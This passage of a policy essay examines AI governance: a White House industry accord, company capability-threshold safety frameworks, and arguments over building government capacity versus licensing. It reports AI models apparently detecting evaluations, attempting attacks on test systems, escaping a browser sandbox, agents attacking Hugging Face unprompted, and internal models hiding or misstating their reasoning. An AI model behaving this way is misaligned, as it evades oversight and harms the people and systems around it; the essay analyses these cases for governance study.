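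### The White House accord

The federal government has meanwhile asked companies for voluntary commitments. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 invited developers to submit unreleased frontier models for a government risk assessment up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* notes that the order forbids mandatory licensing, and argues that such voluntary schemes were never meant to be permanent.

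On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

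The September text had no dates, but the companies agreed to some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

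These deadlines are much shorter than any legislature could manage, and they are public, so outsiders can see if any of the six leading companies misses one. But a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The commitments remain voluntary, and Microsoft and Amazon have not signed them.

The accord is also easy to revise, since the companies and the White House can agree new terms whenever they like, but this flexibility also lets the companies weaken it or gradually abandon it. The present administration must decide when voluntary promises have failed, as the Clinton White House had to with online privacy. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering whether to make the accord binding. The first audits would be a natural time to decide.

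### How each instrument changes

Each of these instruments changes only when someone decides to act or a set date arrives, not automatically when AI reaches a measured level of danger.

| Instrument | What prompts a change | Who can make it | How long it takes | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU list of high-risk uses | A yearly review or new evidence | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Drafting time, then usually three to six months | The list stays as it is |
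| EU computing threshold | Better chips or training methods | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Drafting time, then usually three to six months | The threshold stays at 10^25 |
| EU bans, start dates and high-risk areas | Scheduled reviews or political pressure | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | About eight months for the Omnibus | The current law applies |
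| The Commission's delegated powers | The end of each five-year period | Parliament or the Council can end them | They can revoke them at any time | The powers continue for five more years |
| SB 53 | Yearly recommendations from January 2027 | California's legislature | A new law usually takes effect the following January | The 2025 definitions stay |
| RAISE Act | Yearly reports from the new state office | New York's legislature, with details left to the office | No fixed time | The current law applies |
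| Three-year preemption (draft only) | The end of the three years | Congress | Three years, unless Congress acts sooner | States can enforce their laws again |
| White House accord | The deadlines of December 31 and January 31, or a new agreement | The companies and the White House | As soon as they agree | Nothing, in law |

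## Can capability thresholds take the place of forecasts?

Several AI companies have written rules that require them to change a model's safeguards when tests show that its abilities have changed. Today's AI laws mostly lack such rules. Companies with these rules don't have to forecast when a dangerous ability will appear, but they must still forecast which abilities will be dangerous. They can also rewrite the rules just when the rules start to constrain them.

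### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a promise to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability. Like the triggers in flood planning, it needs no date. A complete commitment specifies the capability, a test for it, the safeguard and who decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. Mengesha and colleagues compare the tests to tripwires, which work whether the capability arrives next month or in ten years.

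Early advocates of the idea meant it for governments, but AI companies adopted it. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind became the third in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted 12 companies with such policies. All 12 policies included an update procedure, but only eight described conditions for halting development.

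### A threshold in use

Anthropic's main weapons threshold in early 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed it needed AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections against misuse and theft.

Nobody can safely test this ability directly, because that would mean watching novices build a weapon. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 lists substitute tests, including trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, long virology problems, and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. Experts also probed the model for dangerous answers.

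An earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had stayed far enough below the threshold but had improved on some of the weapons tasks, so Anthropic began preparing the stronger protections before it knew whether the next model would need them. Opus 4 then did clearly better, and some outside testers reported that its behavior was of a different kind from that of any model they had tested. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company still could not tell whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it launched the model under Level 3 in May 2025 because it could not rule this out.

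That choice matters because tests take longer to interpret as a model gets closer to a threshold. A company that waited for proof would have kept the weaker protections while it was still unsure.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that checked users' requests and Claude's answers and blocked a narrow range of help with biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless requests. They were meant to stop "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defences and could give an attacker help over many weeks. They were not meant to hide single facts, such as the formula for sarin. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for such jailbreaks. To make the model harder to steal, it limited how fast data could leave its systems and required a second person's authorisation for some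 actions.

These protections use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate work. Anthropic reserved the right to remove them if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so the rule allowed safeguards to be loosened as well as tightened. In this case the commitment worked much as intended, although the company chose the tests, judged the results and approved the safeguards itself.

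### Three frameworks compared

The latest published versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Meaningful help to novices in making known weapons | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale |
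| Highest threshold for automated AI research | AI could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress | AI outdoes human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |
| Who decides whether the risk is acceptable | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An unnamed "governance function" |
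| Who approves changes to the framework | The board, after consulting an independent trust | Company leaders, with oversight by a board committee | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review them |

The thresholds for automated research differ most. AI that tripled the pace of progress could cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Mengesha and colleagues add that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed any of these thresholds.

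No outside body can veto a change to any of the three frameworks. Of the three companies, Google DeepMind discloses the least about its decisions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), criticizes the framework for not explaining who can block a release or what happens when staff disagree. OpenAI denies a Financial Times report that it disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

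### When is a revision learning?

Companies revise their frameworks far more often than legislatures revise laws. By July 2026, Anthropic had revised its policy eight times in under three years. Some of the main changes at the three companies were:

| Revision | What it tightened | What it loosened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | More attention to models that act against their developers' wishes | Release of "high risk" models allowed with safeguards; persuasion dropped |
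| Anthropic, May 2025 | Nothing major | Level 3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases | The promise to pause alone |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Earlier thresholds for less severe harm; stronger security | Nothing major |

OpenAI previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the newsletter AI Lab Watch, describes the new version as clearer and better organised but "totally inadequate" on misaligned models.

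The biggest reversal was on pausing. Anthropic's first policy, which PC Gamer quotes, required the company to pause training of more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. The 2026 policy replaced this with two narrower promises. Anthropic will delay a model that could automate AI research if the company has a clear lead over its rivals, or if all rivals with such models have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Neither promise applies if Anthropic has no clear lead and even one rival with such a model lacks strong safeguards, though the company says it would still strongly consider a pause.

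Anthropic gave up an if-then commitment because of a forecast about its rivals. It reasoned that if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace. It admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

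Anthropic's argument is reasonable, and openly revising a promise is better than secretly ignoring it. But competition was the pressure the original promise most needed to withstand. Anthropic changed the promise because keeping it would have been a competitive disadvantage, without having found that the danger was smaller than it had thought.

A revision is more likely to reflect learning if new evidence about a danger or a safeguard prompted it. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic stopped treating an early form of self-copying ability as automatically requiring Level 3, because it concluded that models with that ability did not need such strong protection. The May 2025 change is harder to judge. Anthropic said its main worry was large numbers of people getting past the model's defences, which a few employees stealing the model would not much affect. That is plausible, but the company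 made the change in the month it activated Level 3, and a post called *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused it of weakening its promises.

Outsiders could judge such changes more easily if companies first published them as proposals, as the National Institutes of Health did from 1978 with its genetic engineering rules. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version, with a list of the changes, by the day it takes effect.

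### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's framework has a stronger trigger than the one Anthropic used in 2025. If a model reaches a "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

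On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level in a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. Experts then found that Astra could break out of a well-protected web browser and run commands on the computer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later, with limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

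The Hugging Face break-in in July had also acted as a trigger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training while staff made the company's research systems more secure. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Astra had taken no part in the break-in, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical, so a model could be involved in a serious incident without reaching the highest threshold.

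These delays are good evidence that a voluntary commitment can slow a leading company for some weeks, but weaker evidence that it can stop one. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on August 18 Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still under way. OpenAI was therefore working out what Critical safeguards should be while it prepared a Critical model for release. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. The company was still writing its own framework for doing so.

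### What thresholds and tests can miss

OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria. Someone must be able to describe how AI could cause it and to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this covers only named and measurable dangers. The ozone damage from aerosol cans would have failed the first criterion when the cans went on sale.

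A test can miss an ability even when the danger is on the list. Users may find better prompts or give the model better tools than the testers did, so OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Tests also become less useful over time. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, so the test could not show how much further its ability went. OpenAI also worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

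Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. After the break-in, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a setting designed to invite attacks on the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. This may mean that Astra is better behaved, as OpenAI believes, but a model that detected the test could get the same score. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated.

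A company may also detect a dangerous ability and carry on because of its rivals. OpenAI allows itself to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, though it must announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk. Google DeepMind also allows itself to consider rivals' models when it decides how much risk a release would add. Each allowance makes sense for one company, but if every company uses one, the first careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

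### Margins, wider triggers and outside checks

Developers can allow for imperfect tests by acting before a model reaches the threshold. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, so that a model should not cross a critical level before the next full assessment.

The size of this margin depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose that agents become dangerous when they can complete 100-hour tasks, and that a company tests them every six months. If the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about 1.8-fold between tests, so the company must set its alert at about 55 hours. If it doubles every three and a half months, the alert must be set at about 30 hours. Google DeepMind allows for this by adjusting its alerts or testing more often when progress speeds up. Anthropic dropped a fixed sixfold margin in 2024 because it thought the science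 of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

Companies can also use triggers that don't depend on a particular ability. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for full testing after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or after six months of other improvements. Effective computing power takes into account better training methods as well as more chips. Triggers like these can prompt a search for abilities that nobody has listed, but the company still has to work out what to look for. An incident such as the Hugging Face break-in is stronger evidence of danger, but it comes after some harm has happened.

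Outside reviewers could check whether a company is interpreting its tests too generously. Anthropic now lets its trust request an external review and approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company. But the policy automatically requires a review only when a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. A separate yearly audit checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but does not assess whether its judgements were right.

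Mengesha and colleagues want governments to verify and enforce these commitments, because commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint. California already requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but developers can still rewrite those frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires, so a regulator may not be able to enforce all of it.

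Putting the thresholds themselves into statute would prevent companies from loosening them, but it would also make mistakes harder to correct. Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, after finding it hard to measure. A better arrangement would let companies propose changes and require a regulator's approval for any that weakened a safeguard. The regulator would need enough expertise to judge whether a change fixed a real problem or merely suited the company.

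### The forecast that remains

A company that uses thresholds still has to decide which abilities to watch. In April 2025, OpenAI moved the ability to act alone over long periods from its main list to a research list, because it thought its account of the danger was not yet mature enough. Fifteen months later, hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. OpenAI had warned in its cybersecurity section that a model able to act for long periods might get around its restrictions. But it had focused its monitoring on frontier training runs and models used inside the company, and did not monitor every test in which models used tools.

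The company must also judge what level of ability calls for safeguards, and start work on them early enough to finish in time. London's flood planners can measure a wall's height and calculate when water will flow over it. Nobody can similarly measure how good at virology a model must be before an attack becomes more likely, so Anthropic's threshold is partly a forecast of what people would do with the model's help.

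## Should governments build capacity first and write rules later?

Governments should start building capacity now, because any policy on AI will need officials who can test a model and understand a company's records. The case for delaying rules is weaker. In 2026 the US government had to deal with dangerous models before it had built much capacity, and nobody has settled who should decide when to write the rules.

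Winter and Bullock call their version of this strategy "radical optionality". Optionality is the range of responses still open to a government when it decides to act. In their April 2026 essay, they urge governments to avoid heavy regulation in the short term and use the time to prepare.

### The case for radical optionality

The argument rests on four assumptions:

- AI could bring about a change at least as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
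- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what harm it may cause or how best to govern it.
- A technology with major military uses will need some government oversight sooner or later.
- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the AI exists.

Winter and Bullock think that people who want no new rules usually doubt, at least tacitly, that AI will become very powerful. Almost nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and a government would also intervene if AI had comparable military uses. A government that had not prepared might then impose harsh rules that hurt the industry without protecting the public.

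They also oppose predictive regulation, because governments have a poor record of forecasting technology and find mistaken rules hard to remove. One of their examples is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research, but the bill's threshold would still have become outdated quickly.

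The measures they want now are meant to cost companies little.

| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Companies tell a federal agency about their safety tests and security |
| Audits | Outsiders check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether it follows the plan |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law |
| Testing | Congress puts the federal AI testing centre into law and gives it more money |
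| Security | The government sets standards for protecting models from theft and ties federal contracts to them |
| Hiring | A reserve of private experts advises the government in an emergency |

The paper also proposes letting an agency define "frontier model", so that officials could update the definition without a new law. Reporting duties can be light. By the paper's estimate, a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

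The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited public money on it. They reason that a measure with even a 5 per cent chance of making the transition go better would be worth its cost many times over. This reasoning may justify more than they intend, since stakes that high should also justify some harm to innovation. They answer that slowing AI is also dangerous, because a richer society with better AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. But this answer relies on a forecast, based on the observation that most past technologies did more good than harm.

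### Acting before the capacity exists

The US government needed that capacity less than two months after the essay appeared. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, and companies with early access warned that it could endanger critical infrastructure. The White House first chose a voluntary scheme for testing models before release, but on June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

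The department lifted the order on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on procedures for future models.

This supports Winter and Bullock's warning that an unprepared government will overreact. It also shows that their strategy offers little guidance for a danger that arrives while the capacity is still being built. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, add that Mythos was a fairly easy case. Software companies could use a private version to find and fix flaws in their software, so a few weeks' warning may have been enough. Vaccines and stocks of protective equipment take much longer to prepare.

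Progress since then has been slow. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to write the federal testing centre into law and authorise its funding. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) found in November that the centre still had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its test reports.

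### Who decides when to act?

Bullock (2026) concedes he cannot promise that everyone will agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate, or that officials will never abuse new powers. He and Winter rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They also left wider emergency powers off their list because a government could use them to punish its opponents.

The June order shows that officials can use such powers even when they are left off the list. The Commerce Department used its existing export control powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says these had never before been applied to AI models or to access to those models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also said the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* objects that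 companies' freedom to release models now depends on "standards devised in secret".

Political supervision can also undermine the expertise it is meant to control. According to ABC News, former officials say the White House has asked the testing centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear this could lead officials to alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more money and influence.

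Winter and Bullock suggest, as a partial solution, passing rules that take effect only when a stated trigger occurs. Legislators would decide in advance what justifies action, but like AI companies, they would find it hard to choose the right thresholds.

### Does delay create opponents?

Winter and Bullock worry that early rules will be hard to remove, but the history of Section 230 suggests that the absence of rules can be just as hard to change. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that the timing of regulation matters as much as its content, because market dominance and infrastructure can make a technology's path very hard to reverse. Given the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic already earn, any rule that slows them now is costly.

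AI companies do not oppose every measure. OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase the testing centre's funding, and industry power did not prevent the June order. Delay therefore seems more likely to block legislation than to block emergency action. The government could then shut a model down overnight without being able to pass a considered law about when to do so.

Some options also disappear for physical reasons. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download, or retrieve advanced chips once they have been exported. A government that wants to keep its options open may need to restrict a few such steps early, even if this hinders innovation somewhat.

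### When preparation stops being enough

Winter and Bullock accept that most of their preparatory measures will be redundant if AI progress stalls. They also think governments may need to go beyond preparation and adopt substantive regulation if transformative AI is close and serious dangers are appearing.

Seven months later, there were signs that this second point might be near. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on November 24, Mills (2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources said that the models had become difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Staff disagreed about whether to keep future models inside the companies or stop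 training new ones.

The sources are anonymous, and people who fear a technology may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the replies Mills quotes do not dispute the main account. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back. The models' abilities are not in doubt either, since an unreleased version of Claude had just helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years.

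The report makes a plan that needs several more years look risky, though it does not prove that preparation is no longer enough. It is another reason for reporting and testing rules to cover models that companies use only internally.

### Robust decision making

Radical optionality leaves open which capacities a government should build first. One method for choosing under deep uncertainty is robust decision making. Analysts test each policy against many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it so that it fails less often or less badly. They then watch for signs that one of those conditions is approaching.

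Suppose a health ministry can afford either a stockpile of a flu drug or laboratories that can identify any new virus. The drug would save 100 lives in a flu pandemic and none in a pandemic of another virus, while the laboratories would save 60 in either. If officials think the next pandemic has a 70 per cent chance of being flu, the drug looks better because it would save 70 lives on average. But if they do not trust that estimate, the laboratories are the more robust choice, because they would save 60 lives whichever virus came next.

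Mengesha and colleagues applied this approach to AI emergencies in 2026. They began with four kinds of crisis: loss of control, a dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they chose three either-or questions. For cyberattacks, they asked whether someone intended the harm, whether few or many people had access to the AI, and whether the AI acted without human approval. They then looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers.

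This was meant to stop the list from filling up with whatever people already feared. The US government once planned for disasters using 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, which skewed its list of necessary capabilities.

The team then listed 65 capabilities a government might need, such as the ability to cut off a model that people are already using. For each scenario, raters answered three yes-or-no questions about each capability: whether it was relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings.

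| Decision rule | When a capability counts |
|---|---|
| No regret | It helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| No substitute | It helps at least partly and the response fails without it |
| Worst case | The same as "no substitute", but only in scenarios that threaten human existence |

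### What the pilot found

Coordinating government bodies and acting jointly with other countries both ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was "decisive only", under which mobilising institutions counted in 4 per cent of scenarios and cutting off a model in use came first with 32 per cent.

These results are tentative, and the team says it holds the specific ranking lightly. It rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, gave each at most two ratings, and did the rating itself. The agreement between the five rules is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all five require a capability to be at least partly effective, so one that helps in many scenarios will tend to do well under most of the rules.

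Even so, two of the findings would matter for radical optionality if fuller ratings confirmed them. First, in some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were all indispensable, so a government that had built most of them could still fail. But Winter and Bullock treat even a marginal improvement as worth paying for. Second, the capabilities needed only in the most extreme scenarios were all powers to contain AI by cutting off computing, models, deployments or infrastructure. Some of these would need the kind of emergency authority that Winter and Bullock are reluctant to expand.

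Of the crises in the pilot, cyberattacks also got the highest rating for how well governments could improvise. Yet the administration changed course repeatedly during the Mythos episode, which was about hacking.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend two steps that need few resources and do not depend much on the ratings. A government can name a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and check that it has working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. During the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19, officials had to build such networks after the emergency began. The method can help a government decide what to prepare, but not when to act, because it does not specify triggers.

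### The rival positions

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, favours permissionless innovation. The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his rule that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. He does want some federal action, and urged a House subcommittee to support a clear national framework in place of many state rules.

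His position is strongest where officials know little and mistakes are easy to correct. Fraud and hacking are already crimes, whatever tools the criminal uses, and broad rules would burden many harmless products. The June order supports his distrust of official discretion, since it led Anthropic to cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. But defences that take years to build may not be ready for a near-term threat. Mythos shifted opinion even among people who usually favour restraint. David Sacks, formerly the White House's leading AI adviser, called its risks "more on the real side", according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins.

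Licensing would instead require companies to show that a model is safe before they go ahead. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested a system like the FDA's approval of new drugs. The main advantage of licensing is that a dangerous model stays on hold by default if officials are slow or divided. That is valuable when a mistake could be catastrophic and permanent. To cover models that a company uses only internally, the government would have to require a licence before development rather than before release.

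However, licensing needs even more capacity than radical optionality. Drug regulators can compare patients who took a medicine with patients who did not, but no agreed test shows that a frontier model is safe. An agency without enough experts would either block everything or approve whatever companies submitted. Licence fees could help pay for those experts, just as fees from American drug companies have helped fund the FDA's reviews since 1992. But licensing would not bind developers in other countries unless their governments adopted similar rules.

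*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* proposes a framework for governments' own use of AI, which they already control. Courts, ministries and other public bodies would track what AI can do, sort uses by risk, set triggers for stricter controls and review everything every three or six months. A benefits office might, for example, stop using AI to reject claims if appeals overturned more than 5 per cent of the AI's decisions. The office could do this without requiring anyone else to change. Nobody has yet tested the framework, and it would do little about dangerous models inside AI companies.

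The companies hold much of the evidence that could settle these disagreements, so the reporting that Winter and Bullock want would make even Thierer's case easier to judge.

| Position | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Radical optionality | Officials learn of the next dangerous model early and respond with narrow measures under published standards |
| Permissionless innovation | Powerful models spread widely, existing laws and better defences keep the harm low, and new official powers mostly cause needless shutdowns |
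| Licensing before development | Internal models cause serious harm before release, tests can reliably tell safe models from unsafe ones, and other leading countries adopt similar rules |
| Adaptive risk management in public bodies | Agencies that use it correct errors sooner than similar agencies that do not, and most harm comes from how organisations use AI |
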